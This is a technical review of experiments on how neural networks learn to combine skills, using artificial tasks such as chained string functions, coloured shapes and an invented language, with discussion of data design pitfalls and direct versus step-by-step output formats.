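# How the ability to combine learned skills emerges in training: experiments on artificial tasks

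## What these experiments are and the concepts needed to follow them

To study how neural networks learn to combine skills, researchers train a small network on artificial data that leaves out some combinations, then test it on the missing ones. For example, suppose function A puts the letters of a word in alphabetical order, function B deletes the first letter, and function C writes the word backwards. The training data include A alone ("dbca" becomes "abcd"), B alone ("dbca" becomes "bca"), C alone, and a few two-step chains (A then C, C then B, and B then A), but never A then B. After training, the researchers give the network the instruction "A, B" and the letters "dbca". The right answer is "bcd". A network that has only memorized the training chains has no stored answer for this one, and a network that mixes up the order will produce "abc", the answer to B then A.

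The components here are A, B and C, and a component ability is the ability to carry out one of them. A composition is a chain of components. The composition "A then B" is a held-out composition because the experimenter deliberately excluded it from training. Compositional generalization is success on compositions that did not appear in training but whose components all did.

The same test works with pictures, where the components are properties such as size and color. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained an image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles, which combine two properties that never appeared together in training.

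### The networks and how they train

The function-chain experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens (words, letters or arbitrary symbols), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward part then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) uses sequences that begin with "task tokens" naming the functions in order, followed by six data tokens for the functions to work on. The network generates the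 rest. Because the task tokens name the functions explicitly, a wrong answer can't be blamed on an unclear prompt, as it may be in tests of chatbots.

The picture experiments use diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, and the network has to predict that noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise the network predicts. A conditional diffusion model also receives a description of the image it should produce. Commercial systems take this description as text, but *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) uses three binary digits, one each for shape, colour and size, so that 000 stands for a large red circle. The paper avoids text because a language model would have to process it first and might blur the concepts together. It would then be unclear whether a failure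 to combine them came from the image generator.

Both kinds of network learn by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For a transformer, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct next token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. For a diffusion model, it is the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. In each training step, the computer takes a handful of examples, calculates the loss, works out whether raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) would reduce it, and shifts them all slightly in those directions.

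The training loss doesn't include the held-out compositions, so if the network learns to handle them, it does so as a by-product of fitting the training examples. Experimenters therefore pause training at intervals, test the network on the held-out compositions, and plot its accuracy against the number of training steps. Some researchers plot accuracy against the amount of data or the size of the network instead. Emergence, in the loose sense, is a sudden rise in any of these curves.

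Researchers can score a string of letters by comparing it with the right answer, but to score a generated image they must first identify what it shows. To avoid inspecting every image by eye, Okawa and colleagues trained three probes. A probe is a classifier that identifies one property, in this case the shape, colour or size of the object in the image. The score for "small blue triangle" is the product of the probabilities that the three probes assign to "small", "blue" and "triangle", so three probabilities of 0.5 would give a score of 0.125. Researchers can also apply probes to a network's internal activity. Ramesh and colleagues applied their transformer's own output layer to the activity at earlier points in the network to find where the right answer first becomes readable.

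### New inputs and new combinations

A network generalizes in the ordinary sense when it performs a task from its training on a new input. In the toy example, that would mean doing A then C, a chain included in training, on a new word. Compositional generalization requires a correct answer for a chain that was not in training. A network can do very well at one kind of generalization while failing badly at the other.

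Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, build the distinction into their data. The training and test sets share no chains, but the strings in both come from the same distribution. Their transformers scored 90–100% when applying trained chains to new strings, so when such a network fails on a new chain, unfamiliar strings are not the cause.

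Ramesh and colleagues write the goal as an equation. Let M be the network, x the data and F1 to FL the functions in the order of application. Then M composes if

M([F1, F2, …, FL, x]) = FL(… F2(F1(x)) …)

for any selection of functions from the set, and not just for the selections in the training data. For images, Okawa and colleagues count differences. A concept class is a set of images that share specified values, such as small blue circles, and the concept distance between two classes is the number of values in which they differ. A model generalizes compositionally if it can generate a class at a distance of at least one from every class in training. Small blue circles differ from large blue circles only in size, so the test class in the experiment by Park and colleagues lies at distance one.

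These definitions count a composition as new if its label is new, but two chains with different labels can still do the same thing to every input. Pruthi and colleagues attribute many apparent successes to this loophole.

### A run of negative results

The question predates deep learning. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and that neural networks did not explain why. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one word at a time, and tested them using SCAN. SCAN is a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means a left turn followed by a jump.

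The best network scored 99.8% on a random fifth of the commands, which were held back from training. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%. In the hardest test, training contained "jump" only by itself, along with the full range of commands for other verbs ("run twice", "walk opposite left" and so on). The best network got 1.2% of the composed "jump" commands right. A follow-up by Loula and colleagues, summarized in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), tested new phrases made only of familiar words, such as "jump around right". It found more signs of systematic behaviour but reached the same conclusion.

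Two details of the SCAN study look more important now than they did then. Like "jump", "turn left" appeared in training only by itself, yet the best network reached 90.3% on commands that combined it with other words. Lake and Baroni thought this was because a left turn occurs in the correct answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jump action occurs only in the answer to "jump". When they added a few composed "jump" commands to training, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with eight examples and 88.4% with 32. They took the gradual rise as a sign that the networks were not learning rules. It also shows how much accuracy depends on what the training set includes.

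Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, reduced the problem to table lookup. Each table assigns to every three-bit string another three-bit string, one-to-one and arbitrarily. If table g turns 000 into 010, and table c turns 010 into 101, then the chain of g followed by c turns 000 into 101. Learning a table requires only memorization, so a network that knows both tables but fails on the chain has failed to combine them. The researchers withheld two inputs from each of the 64 chains but no chain as a whole, so this was not strictly a test on held-out compositions. Of 50,000 networks, about 2% scored above 80% and 0.75% above 90%. A network of the same design got 96% of cases right when the researchers specified what its internal states should be, so a solution existed that ordinary training seldom found. Transformers did no better when the test chains were longer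 than the training chains, according to *The Neural Data Router* (2021).

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved closer to natural language by training networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The training set includes "A hedgehog ate the cake" but no sentence in which a hedgehog is the object of a verb, while the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16–35% on new combinations like this one. Across runs that differed only in their random seed, the score on new combinations had a standard deviation of 6–8 points.

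Later work found that these failures, though correctly measured, were in large part due to the training sets, which makes them much weaker evidence about the networks themselves. *ReCOGS* (2023) traced part of the COGS gap to incidental details of the notation for the formulas. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) tested one of the hardest COGS cases, in which phrases like "the cake on the table" occur only as objects in training but appear as subjects in the test. Transformers scored about 2%. The researchers then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training set (with participles, adjectives, relative clauses and plurals, and finally two invented constructions), along with some verb tenses that made little difference. They never added the tested combination, yet accuracy rose to 92.4%. With a training set that had as much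 extra text but no new kinds of phrase, accuracy stayed at 1.7%. In their variants of SCAN, the same sort of variety raised scores from 0–3% to between 60% and 90%.

### Large language models and the turn to artificial data

Meanwhile, large language models had begun to show abilities that nobody had predicted from smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition and subtraction, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), and Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion. Each of these scores comes from a separate, finished model, whereas a training curve follows a single network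 as it trains. Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for the jumps, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness itself as contested.

Composition was a plausible explanation, because a model will seem unable to do a task that requires several abilities at once until it has learned the last of them. But this is hard to check in a large language model. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the training data are generally unknown, so a correct answer to a problem that looks new may have been memorized, and nobody can list the component abilities that the model started from. Three years later, Pruthi and colleagues still call the contents of these training sets "largely unknown".

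In 2023 two overlapping teams, those of Okawa and of Ramesh, instead built artificial data and trained small networks only on that. Okawa and colleagues compare this to neuroscience, where researchers work out a mechanism in a simple animal, such as a mouse or fruit fly, and then test the idea on the human brain. With artificial data the experimenter knows every component and every composition in the training set, can change one property of the data at a time, and can retrain after each change. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues did the same with an invented language that has its own grammar and its own rules about which words go together, just as in English "walk" doesn't normally go with "telephone".

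The findings have depended on the method. Earlier studies mostly reported failure, but Ramesh and colleagues trained transformers on about 100 chains and saw near-perfect results on some 3,000 others, as long as the networks wrote out every intermediate result. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their own observations directly to large models.

Anyone who runs such an experiment, or judges one, has to settle ten things, roughly in this order:

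1. What the components are and how they combine: functions on strings, properties of shapes, or the words of an invented language.
2. Whether the network outputs only the final result of a chain (the direct format) or every intermediate result before it (the step-by-step format).
3. Which compositions to hold out, and how to make sure that they are new in effect as well as in name.
4. How many compositions to train on, and which. Single functions alone were not enough in the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues.
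5. Which measure of success to plot, since a jump on one measure can be a gentle slope on another.
6. How to track the order in which components and compositions appear during training.
7. Whether to look for hidden capabilities, meaning abilities that an intervention can draw out of a network before ordinary prompts can.
8. Whether to predict the moment of emergence in advance, for which Lubana and colleagues borrow percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered links join separate clusters into one very large one.
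9. How to find out which parts of the trained network do the combining.
10. How much of the result to believe of a large pretrained model.

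## Building the artificial data

The founding experiments of 2023 and 2024 used three kinds of program to generate data: one draws coloured shapes, one applies a chain of functions to short strings, and one writes sentences in an invented language. All three are simple enough to rebuild from the published descriptions, though each description has a gap or an error that anyone rebuilding the program has to fix.

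### Coloured shapes

Okawa and colleagues describe an object by its concept variables, the properties that can differ from one object to the next. Their variables are shape (circle or triangle), size (large or small) and colour (red or blue), which give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 concept classes. Other properties, such as the object's location, vary freely within a class. Drawing each class as a point and joining classes that differ in one value produces a cube, called the concept graph. The concept distance between two classes is the number of edges on the shortest route between them.

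The three digits of a class's label stand for shape, size and colour, in that order.

| Label | Object | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | large red circle | training |
| 100 | large red triangle | training |
| 010 | small red circle | training |
| 001 | large blue circle | training |
| 110 | small red triangle | test, distance 1 |
| 101 | large blue triangle | test, distance 1 |
| 011 | small blue circle | test, distance 1 |
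| 111 | small blue triangle | test, distance 2 |

Four training classes are the minimum needed to show each variable changing on its own. They also make some values more common than others. If each class has the same number of objects, three quarters of the training objects are red, three quarters are large and three quarters are circles.

The paper's list of training classes contains a slip, describing 010 as a large blue circle and 001 as a small blue circle. If that list were right, the small blue triangle would be at distance one from the training data and no class would be at distance two, but the main experiment needs a class at distance two. The rest of the paper mostly follows the order in the table.

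Okawa and colleagues rendered 5,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels, each with one object on a blank background. "Large" and "red" cover a range of sizes and hues, so the images within a class differ. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reuses the design under the name Shapes2D with slightly more data (1,500 images for each of the four training classes).

To score a class, Okawa and colleagues generated 50 images and ran the three probes on each. Besides the product of probabilities, their appendix gives a second score, which is the fraction of the 50 images on which all three probes pick the right value. The two scores can differ a lot. If every probe gives the right value a probability of 0.6, the first score is 0.216 and the second is 1.

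The probes may also be unreliable. Okawa and colleagues trained them on the diffusion model's own training data, and they scored 100% on test images from the same dataset. But if that data contained only the four training classes, the probes weren't trained on blue triangles either, so they too would have to combine learned features to classify one correctly. The researchers did compare the probes' classifications with averages of the generated images and found that they agreed. Anyone rebuilding the experiment can avoid this problem by training the probes on all eight classes, because only the image generator has to be trained without the held-out ones.

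A probe trained to label images "circle" or "triangle" outputs one of those labels even when the image shows two circles or a smear. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured the images directly instead of using trained probes. To check size, their program separates the object from the background, counts its pixels and computes the radius as √(area/π). The image passes if the overlap between the generated and intended discs is at least 90% of the total area they cover together. Other rules find the object's centre, match its colour to the nearest reference colour, and count the separate objects. These rules need clean synthetic images, but they don't depend on what another network has learned.

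Park and colleagues built a second version to study how strongly each concept shows in the data. They drew 2,048 images per class at 32 × 32 pixels, placing the circles at random and varying only their colour and size. Their network receives the actual size and amounts of red, green and blue instead of binary digits, so a "red" circle might have a red value anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9.

Artificial data lets researchers adjust the concept signal, which is how much an image changes when the value of one concept changes slightly. If G turns a list of concept values z into an image, the signal for the i-th concept is |∂G/∂zᵢ|. Park and colleagues centred red on (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue on (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) for a strong colour signal, and on (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) for a weak one. They also narrowed the range of shades within each class in the same proportion. Otherwise, moving the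 centres closer would have made the two ranges almost touch, and the network might have reached the held-out class by extrapolating slightly from shades it had already seen, without learning to treat colour and size separately.

### Chained functions

After the task tokens, Ramesh and colleagues' generator adds six data tokens. It draws each one at random from a vocabulary of ten, so there are a million possible data strings.

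The functions come from two families, bijections and permutations. A bijection replaces each symbol using a one-to-one lookup table, with the same table for all six positions. Ten symbols allow 10! = 3,628,800 such tables. A permutation rearranges the symbols in one of 6! = 720 ways. Chaining two members of a family always gives another member of the same family, so five lookup tables in a row have the same effect as one.

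Take the digits 0 to 9 as the vocabulary, and these two bijections:

| Input symbol | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 7 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| G | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

F turns the string 3 1 4 1 5 9 into 9 4 2 4 8 5, and G turns that into 7 1 8 1 4 0. Applying G first gives 6 3 1 3 0 7, which F then turns into 1 9 4 9 7 3. The result depends on the order of the functions and can't be guessed from the symbols alone.

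In the standard experiment, a chain has five positions, and Ramesh and colleagues assign four bijections to each. Any position can also hold the identity, which leaves the string unchanged and so allows chains of fewer than five functions. This gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 functions in total.

An in-order chain uses each function only in its assigned position. With five choices at each of five positions, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 in-order chains. One of them does nothing, 20 apply a single function, 160 apply two, 640 three, 1,280 four and 1,024 five. If any position can take any of the 21 functions, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 chains. A chain is out-of-order if it uses a function outside its assigned position, and its displacement is the number of positions that hold a function assigned to another position. For example, if F belongs to position one and G to position two, then "G, F" followed by three identities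 has a displacement of two.

Tying functions to positions is meant to imitate a bias in real data. For example, multiplication in web text mostly involves numbers of one to three digits, so a language model is trained on the skill in only some of the settings where it might be needed.

Ramesh and colleagues use two main kinds of training set. They use "Base", which contains the 21 chains with at most one function other than the identity, to test whether learning the components alone is enough. "Random" contains a set number of in-order chains picked at random. Each training set has 100,000 sequences. They test each chain on 1,000 strings. From the four million chains whose functions can appear in any order, they sample up to 1,000 for each combination of displacement and number of active functions.

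The score is the share of correct symbols among the last six. Pruthi and colleagues, who use a similar generator, give credit only if the whole string is right. A string with one wrong symbol therefore scores 83% on the first measure and zero on the second. Random guessing averages 10% on the first and one in a million on the second.

The description is unclear about how many task tokens stand for the identity. Ramesh and colleagues count 21 task tokens in their theoretical analysis, but when they inspect a trained network they mention five tokens that all stand for the identity, which would bring the total to 25. Anyone rebuilding the data has to choose one of these counts and use it throughout.

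### An invented language

Lubana and colleagues use an artificial language with two layers. A probabilistic grammar determines the order of parts of speech, and type constraints limit which words can go together.

The grammar starts from the symbol "sentence" and keeps replacing symbols, choosing each replacement at random with fixed probabilities, until only parts of speech are left.

| Symbol | Replacements, with probabilities |
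|---|---|
| sentence | subject phrase + verb phrase (1.0) |
| subject phrase | subject term (0.8); subject phrase + conjunction + subject phrase (0.2) |
| verb phrase | linking verb + descriptor term (0.4); verb + preposition + object phrase (0.4); verb phrase + conjunction + verb phrase (0.2) |
| object phrase | object term (0.7); object term + conjunction + object phrase (0.3) |
| subject term | adjective + subject (0.8); subject (0.2) |
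| object term | adjective + object (0.8); object (0.2) |
| descriptor term | adjective + descriptor (0.8); descriptor (0.2) |

The pattern "adjective, subject, linking verb, adjective, descriptor" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 20%. Some phrases can contain phrases of the same kind, which would let sentences grow without limit, so Lubana and colleagues cap them at 75 tokens. Their published rules never produce an adverb, although their sample sentences contain adverbs. The missing rule presumably lets a verb stand alone or with an adverb, but readers have to get its probabilities from the team's code.

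The program then fills the pattern with words. The vocabulary has 900 entities (the subjects and objects), 18,000 properties, 200 verbs, 20 adjectives, 20 adverbs, three prepositions, two conjunctions and two linking verbs. A finished sentence looks like "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496".

To set the type constraints, Lubana and colleagues divide the entities and properties among ten non-overlapping classes, each with 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Every property is valid for every entity in its class, so there are 90 × 1,800 = 162,000 valid pairs per class and 1.62 million in total. The training data includes only 15% of these pairs, chosen at random, so an entity appears with about 270 of its 1,800 properties. The other 1.38 million pairs are the held-out compositions. To get them right, a network has to infer from overlaps among the pairs it has seen that, say, "man" and "lawyer"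 belong to the same class.

If the pattern has a verb, the program picks it first and then chooses objects and subjects that the verb allows. Next it picks descriptors from the properties linked to the entity, and then adjectives. Adverbs, prepositions, conjunctions and linking verbs are unrestricted.

Each training example presents its sentence as one of three tasks:

- In free generation (80% of examples), the network writes any valid sentence.
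- In unscrambling (10%), it receives the words of a sentence in random order and has to restore the original.
- In conditional generation (10%), it receives a few words and has to write a valid sentence that includes them.

For free generation, a parser checks the grammar, and a second program looks up whether the entities, verbs and properties are allowed together. With ten classes of equal size, a network that writes perfect grammar but picks properties at random will pass the descriptor check 10% of the time. Unscrambling has a strict score (whether the whole sentence matches) and a lenient one (the share of words in the right place). Conditional generation is scored by the share of required words that appear in the output. This is a weak test on its own because copying the required words in any order would earn a perfect score. Lubana and colleagues check grammar and types separately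 for this task.

Most of their evaluations draw on all valid pairs, including the 15% seen in training. As a control, they also measure the probability the network assigns to grammatical sentences with mismatched words and to shuffled sentences. This detects a network that treats every pair as valid. Such a network would do well on unseen valid pairs, but it would assign just as much probability to the mismatched sentences.

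### Fresh samples and repeated samples

Lubana and colleagues use online sampling, in which the program generates a new batch of 128 sentences for each training step and then discards it. Over 100,000 steps, the network trains on 12.8 million sentences, which are unlikely to repeat. The horizontal axis of a training curve therefore measures both the number of steps and the amount of data. The other generators produce a fixed dataset that the network goes through repeatedly. Ramesh and colleagues make 100 passes over their 100,000 sequences, and Park and colleagues reuse about 6,000 images for 20,000 steps.

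The difference matters because of grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples perfectly and only much later improves suddenly on the test examples. The usual explanations start from a phase in which the network has memorized a fixed training set. Online sampling provides no such set, so Lubana and colleagues argue that these explanations are unlikely to account for the sudden gains in their experiments.

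That argument holds for sentences but less well for the facts inside them. The same 15% of pairs, about 243,000, are available throughout training. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a quarter of sentences describe a property, or 32 in each batch, so each pair should appear around 13 times over a full run. The network can therefore memorize pairs, and the researchers describe a memorizing phase for this part of the language.

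For the shapes, the case against grokking needs a different argument. Park and colleagues point out that grokking studies, such as those on modular arithmetic, usually don't test on out-of-distribution data, whereas their own test class is missing from training. Okawa and colleagues, however, call their late rise reminiscent of grokking. The tests differ, but because the data are repeated, the set-up alone can't rule out that memorization plays a part.

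### What each generator can vary and what it leaves out

| | Coloured shapes | Chained functions | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out composition | a class, such as small blue triangles | a chain of functions | a pair of entity and property |
| Easy to vary | contrast, frequency of each class, distance from training | number, order and type of functions; output format | number of entities, properties and classes; share of pairs shown |
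| Left out | relations between objects, concepts within concepts | branching, working out which function a task needs | overlapping classes, exceptions |

All three begin with perfectly clear instructions, whereas real prompts are vaguer. Park and colleagues add vagueness in adjustable amounts. They train a model on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but remove the word "red" from a chosen share of the red triangles' labels, from none to all. They then ask the model for a blue triangle, using the full label.

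Park and colleagues assume in their definitions that concepts vary independently, but withholding a combination from the training data makes them correlated. If small blue circles are missing, every small circle is red. In one variant, Okawa and colleagues deliberately strengthened the correlation by replacing the small red circles with small blue triangles, so that every small object was a blue triangle. By default, none of the generators reproduces the looser correlations among many concepts found in real images, where strawberries are nearly always red and often appear with leaves and bowls.

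The artificial data mostly lack hierarchy. Park and colleagues note that their set-up does not include hierarchical or relational concepts, and Pruthi and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend from straight chains to branching ones. The invented language does nest phrases inside phrases, but none of its classes contains another, shares members with another, or has exceptions, such as a bird that cannot fly.

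### Design faults to look for

The worst mistake is to hold out a composition that differs from a training composition only in its label. Identity padding can easily cause this. If all five positions share the same four functions, then F followed by four identities does the same thing as an identity followed by F and three more identities. Ramesh and colleagues note that, in this variant, only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 of the 3,125 possible labels do different things. For 20 functions in any order, the same calculation gives 3,368,421, so at least 700,000 of the 4,084,101 chains are duplicates. In-order chains avoid this problem because each function can appear in only one position.

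Mixing the two families creates another kind of duplicate. Reversing a string and then applying F gives the same result as applying F and then reversing it (5 8 4 2 4 9 in the example above), as does combining any bijection with any permutation in either order. Ramesh and colleagues avoid these duplicates by always using the same order, but a test that trains on one order and holds out the other would not test the model on a new function. Pruthi and colleagues guard against duplicates by running every pair of chains on 1,000 random strings and comparing the outputs. Six random lookup tables without the identity produced no duplicates, though everyday operations such as sorting or keeping only the vowels often do.

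Scoring trained and unseen chains together inflates the result. Ramesh and colleagues average over all 3,125 in-order chains. With 100 training chains this hardly matters, but with 2,000, a network that had only memorized its training chains would still score at least 64%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that this is why the earlier study found weak success where they themselves found none. They also blame identity padding, but this is less convincing because the chains in that experiment were in-order.

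It's also easy to change two things at once. Ramesh and colleagues keep the total at 100,000 sequences, so a training set of 25 chains has about 4,000 examples of each chain, while one of 2,000 chains has about 50. The two sets therefore differ in both the number of chains and the number of examples per chain. Sethi and colleagues set these two numbers separately. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) independently varies the size of the dataset, the balance between concepts and the number of withheld pairs. When some pairs are removed, it adds examples of the remaining pairs to keep the total comparable.

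Uneven module coverage is a fault only if the experimenter didn't intend it. Ramesh and colleagues restrict functions to certain positions to study the effect. A random split can create the same restriction by accident, and a model may then fail on the test chains only because some function never came first in training. The experimenter can check for this by counting how often each function fills each position, and follows each other function, in both the training and test sets.

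Finally, many image generators are trained with some of their labels blanked out, so that at generation time a program can compare the predictions with and without the label and exaggerate the difference. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports that blanking labels severely harmed compositional generalization on a dataset of shapes and colours, and drops the practice. Park and colleagues blanked 20% of their labels and still got some networks to generalize, but they marked a blank with a row of −1s because the usual zeros would have been too close to the values of real colours.

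## Choosing whether the model writes out intermediate results

For the string 3 1 4 1 5 9 and the earlier lookup tables F and G, a network trained in the direct format learns to write only 7 1 8 1 4 0, while one trained in the step-by-step format learns to write 9 4 2 4 8 5 first and then 7 1 8 1 4 0. The step-by-step format is a simplified version of the "chain of thought" that a language model writes before answering a question.

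### The same functions in both formats

Ramesh and colleagues found that about 100 training chains were enough for a 12-layer transformer to learn all 3,125 in-order chains of five bijections in the step-by-step format, but the same transformer failed in the direct format even after training on 2,000. The direct format also failed on chains of two bijections. With 25 choices for each bijection, there are 625 pairs, and a network trained on 500 of them failed on the other 125. Pruthi and colleagues later found an even sharper contrast using six random bijections. On unseen chains of two to six functions, direct networks scored 0% and step-by-step networks scored close to 100%.

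Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee success. Ramesh and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on 50 chains in the step-by-step format. Several got almost every symbol right on the training chains, but none got more than 29% right on new ones, where guessing gives 10%.

The direct format sometimes works too. When each chain consisted of one of 25 permutations and one of 25 bijections, training on 250 of the 625 pairs was enough for the network to handle all of them. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this works because permutations affect only the positions of symbols and bijections only their values. A transformer also has a separate part suited to each job, attention for changing positions and the feed-forward part for changing values.

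This exception counts against Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that direct networks succeed only when a test chain computes the same function as some training chain. No two of these 625 pairs compute the same function, so duplicates can't explain the result.

### Why a single pass is harder

Ramesh and colleagues trace the difficulty to the order of the network's layers:

1. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.
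2. To compute F then G, the network needs the result of F before it can apply G. The weights that carry out G must therefore sit in a later layer than the weights that carry out F.
3. To compute G then F, the weights for F must sit in a later layer than those for G.
4. A network with one copy of each function can therefore compute only one of the two chains. To compute both, it needs a second copy of at least one function, for example F, G and F again in three successive layers.
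5. If any function can appear anywhere in a chain of length L, the simplest solution is a copy of every function at each of L depths. Training has to create each copy separately, because learning F in one layer does not put it into another.

The step-by-step format avoids the problem. The network writes the result of F into the sequence and then starts again from its first layer, so one copy of each function is enough for any order.

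Ramesh and colleagues turn this into a rough estimate of how many training chains each format needs, using the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to get at least one of each of n coupons. Suppose there are 20 functions, any of which can fill any of five positions. In the step-by-step format, each chain supplies five coupons towards a single collection of 20, so completing it takes about 14 chains on average. In the direct format, each position has its own collection of 20, and completing all five takes about 100 chains. In general, the direct format needs roughly L times as many chains, where L is the number of positions.

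Ramesh and colleagues also prove that there are networks that can solve a simplified task with three functions and a single data token. For the step-by-step format, one layer is enough. Its attention mechanism retrieves the task token for the current step, and its feed-forward network looks up the answer in a table with one entry for each combination of function and symbol. With 21 functions and ten symbols, the table takes 210 hidden units, while the trained networks needed about 500. For the direct format, the proof uses three layers, one for each function. The researchers conjecture that a much shallower network would have to be enormously wide. A single layer could store every chain as a separate function, but there are 21⁵, or about four million, possible chains of five functions drawn from 21.

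However, none of this explains why the direct format failed with 2,000 training chains. In that experiment, each function had its own position in the chain, so no function had to come before another in some chains and after it in others. A network could handle all 3,125 chains by applying the functions for position one in an early layer, those for position two in the next, and so on, without a second copy of any function. The network's 12 layers were enough for this, and the 2,000 chains gave it enough examples of every function, about 400 each.

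The training data also contained the information needed to work out the missing chains. Suppose that a network knows the overall effect of three chains: F₁ then G₁, F₁ then G₂, and F₂ then G₁. Because bijections can be undone, these three determine the fourth. Start with F₂ then G₁, undo F₁ then G₁, and apply F₁ then G₂:

G₂F₁ · (G₁F₁)⁻¹ · G₁F₂ = G₂F₂

(The functions on each side apply from right to left.) With 500 of the 625 pairs in training, there are about 300 such ways to work out a typical missing pair.

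This leaves the training process as the most likely cause. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that training settles on weights that memorize the training chains, and that these weights reduce the loss just as well as weights that combine functions. They add that recovering individual bijections from their combined effects resembles the hard algebra problem of finding a smallest set of elements that generates a whole group. So the failure of the direct format is evidence about what ordinary training finds, and it doesn't show that a transformer of this size can't do the task.

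### From D tasks to Dᵀ tasks

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact account of how few training tasks can be enough. In its framework, a task has T steps, and each step performs one of D possible operations, so there are Dᵀ tasks. The learner has to infer a new task's operations from worked examples in the prompt, which include the output of every step.

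Their theorem says that a learner exists which identifies all the operations of a new task with a probability of at least 98%, provided that:

- the number of training tasks, drawn uniformly at random, is n ≥ D ln(100DT), and
- the prompt for the new task contains at least 2 ln(100Tn)/c² worked examples, where c measures how easily the examples reveal which of two operations is in use.

The first condition is another case of coupon collecting. A particular operation at a particular step is missing from all n training tasks with probability (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n/D). There are DT combinations of operation and step, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most DT·e^(−n/D). Setting this bound to 1/100 gives n = D ln(100DT). T appears only inside the logarithm, so longer chains require hardly any more training tasks, even though the number of possible tasks grows exponentially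 with T.

The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each training task and an idealized statistical learner, so Abedsoltan and colleagues tested transformers on parity. A parity task has k secret positions in a string of d bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits there are 1. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 with secret positions 1, 3 and 4, the answer is 1. In the step-by-step format, the network writes the running parity after each secret position, here 1, 0, 1. Each step then has only d possible operations, one for each position that could come next.

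With ten bits and two secret positions, there are 45 tasks. Networks that gave only the answer scored barely above chance on held-out tasks, no matter how many of the other tasks they trained on, while networks that wrote the running parity came close to 100%. The researchers then used 15 bits and increased the number of secret positions from three to seven, which raised the number of tasks from about 500 to about 6,500. In every case, training on about 122 tasks gave more than 95% accuracy on new ones. For seven secret positions, the theorem calls for 139 training tasks and, since c is ½ for parity, 92 worked examples in the prompt.

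In the direct format, which has no intermediate results, each of the 6,435 parity functions with seven secret positions counts as a separate operation in a one-step task. D is then 6,435, and the same formula gives about 86,000 random draws, many times the total number of tasks. This fits what the experiment found, but it doesn't prove that direct networks must fail, because the theorem only gives a number of tasks that is sufficient, and fewer might be enough.

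The prediction about length held for arithmetic but not for translation. On chains of additions and multiplications, training on a few hundred tasks was enough for the networks to handle more than 33 million, and the number needed grew with T about as slowly as the theorem predicts. But when the networks translated a word through a series of languages, the number needed grew in proportion to T. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate over the steps, which the theorem does not account for. A network that gets each step right 95% of the time will get only about 60% of ten-step chains entirely right. The bound also assumes that the training tasks are sampled at random. When training left out every task with bit 5 as its second secret position, accuracy on those tasks fell to chance.

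### Finding a route through a graph

In these experiments, the prompt or its examples determine each step. Real problems often leave the steps open, so a solver has to choose them as well as carry them out. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) study this in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, using a graph of points joined by one-way links. A two-layer transformer has to decide whether a route exists between two points. In the direct format, it receives the two points and answers "path" or "no path". In the stepwise format, it first writes a route, point by point.

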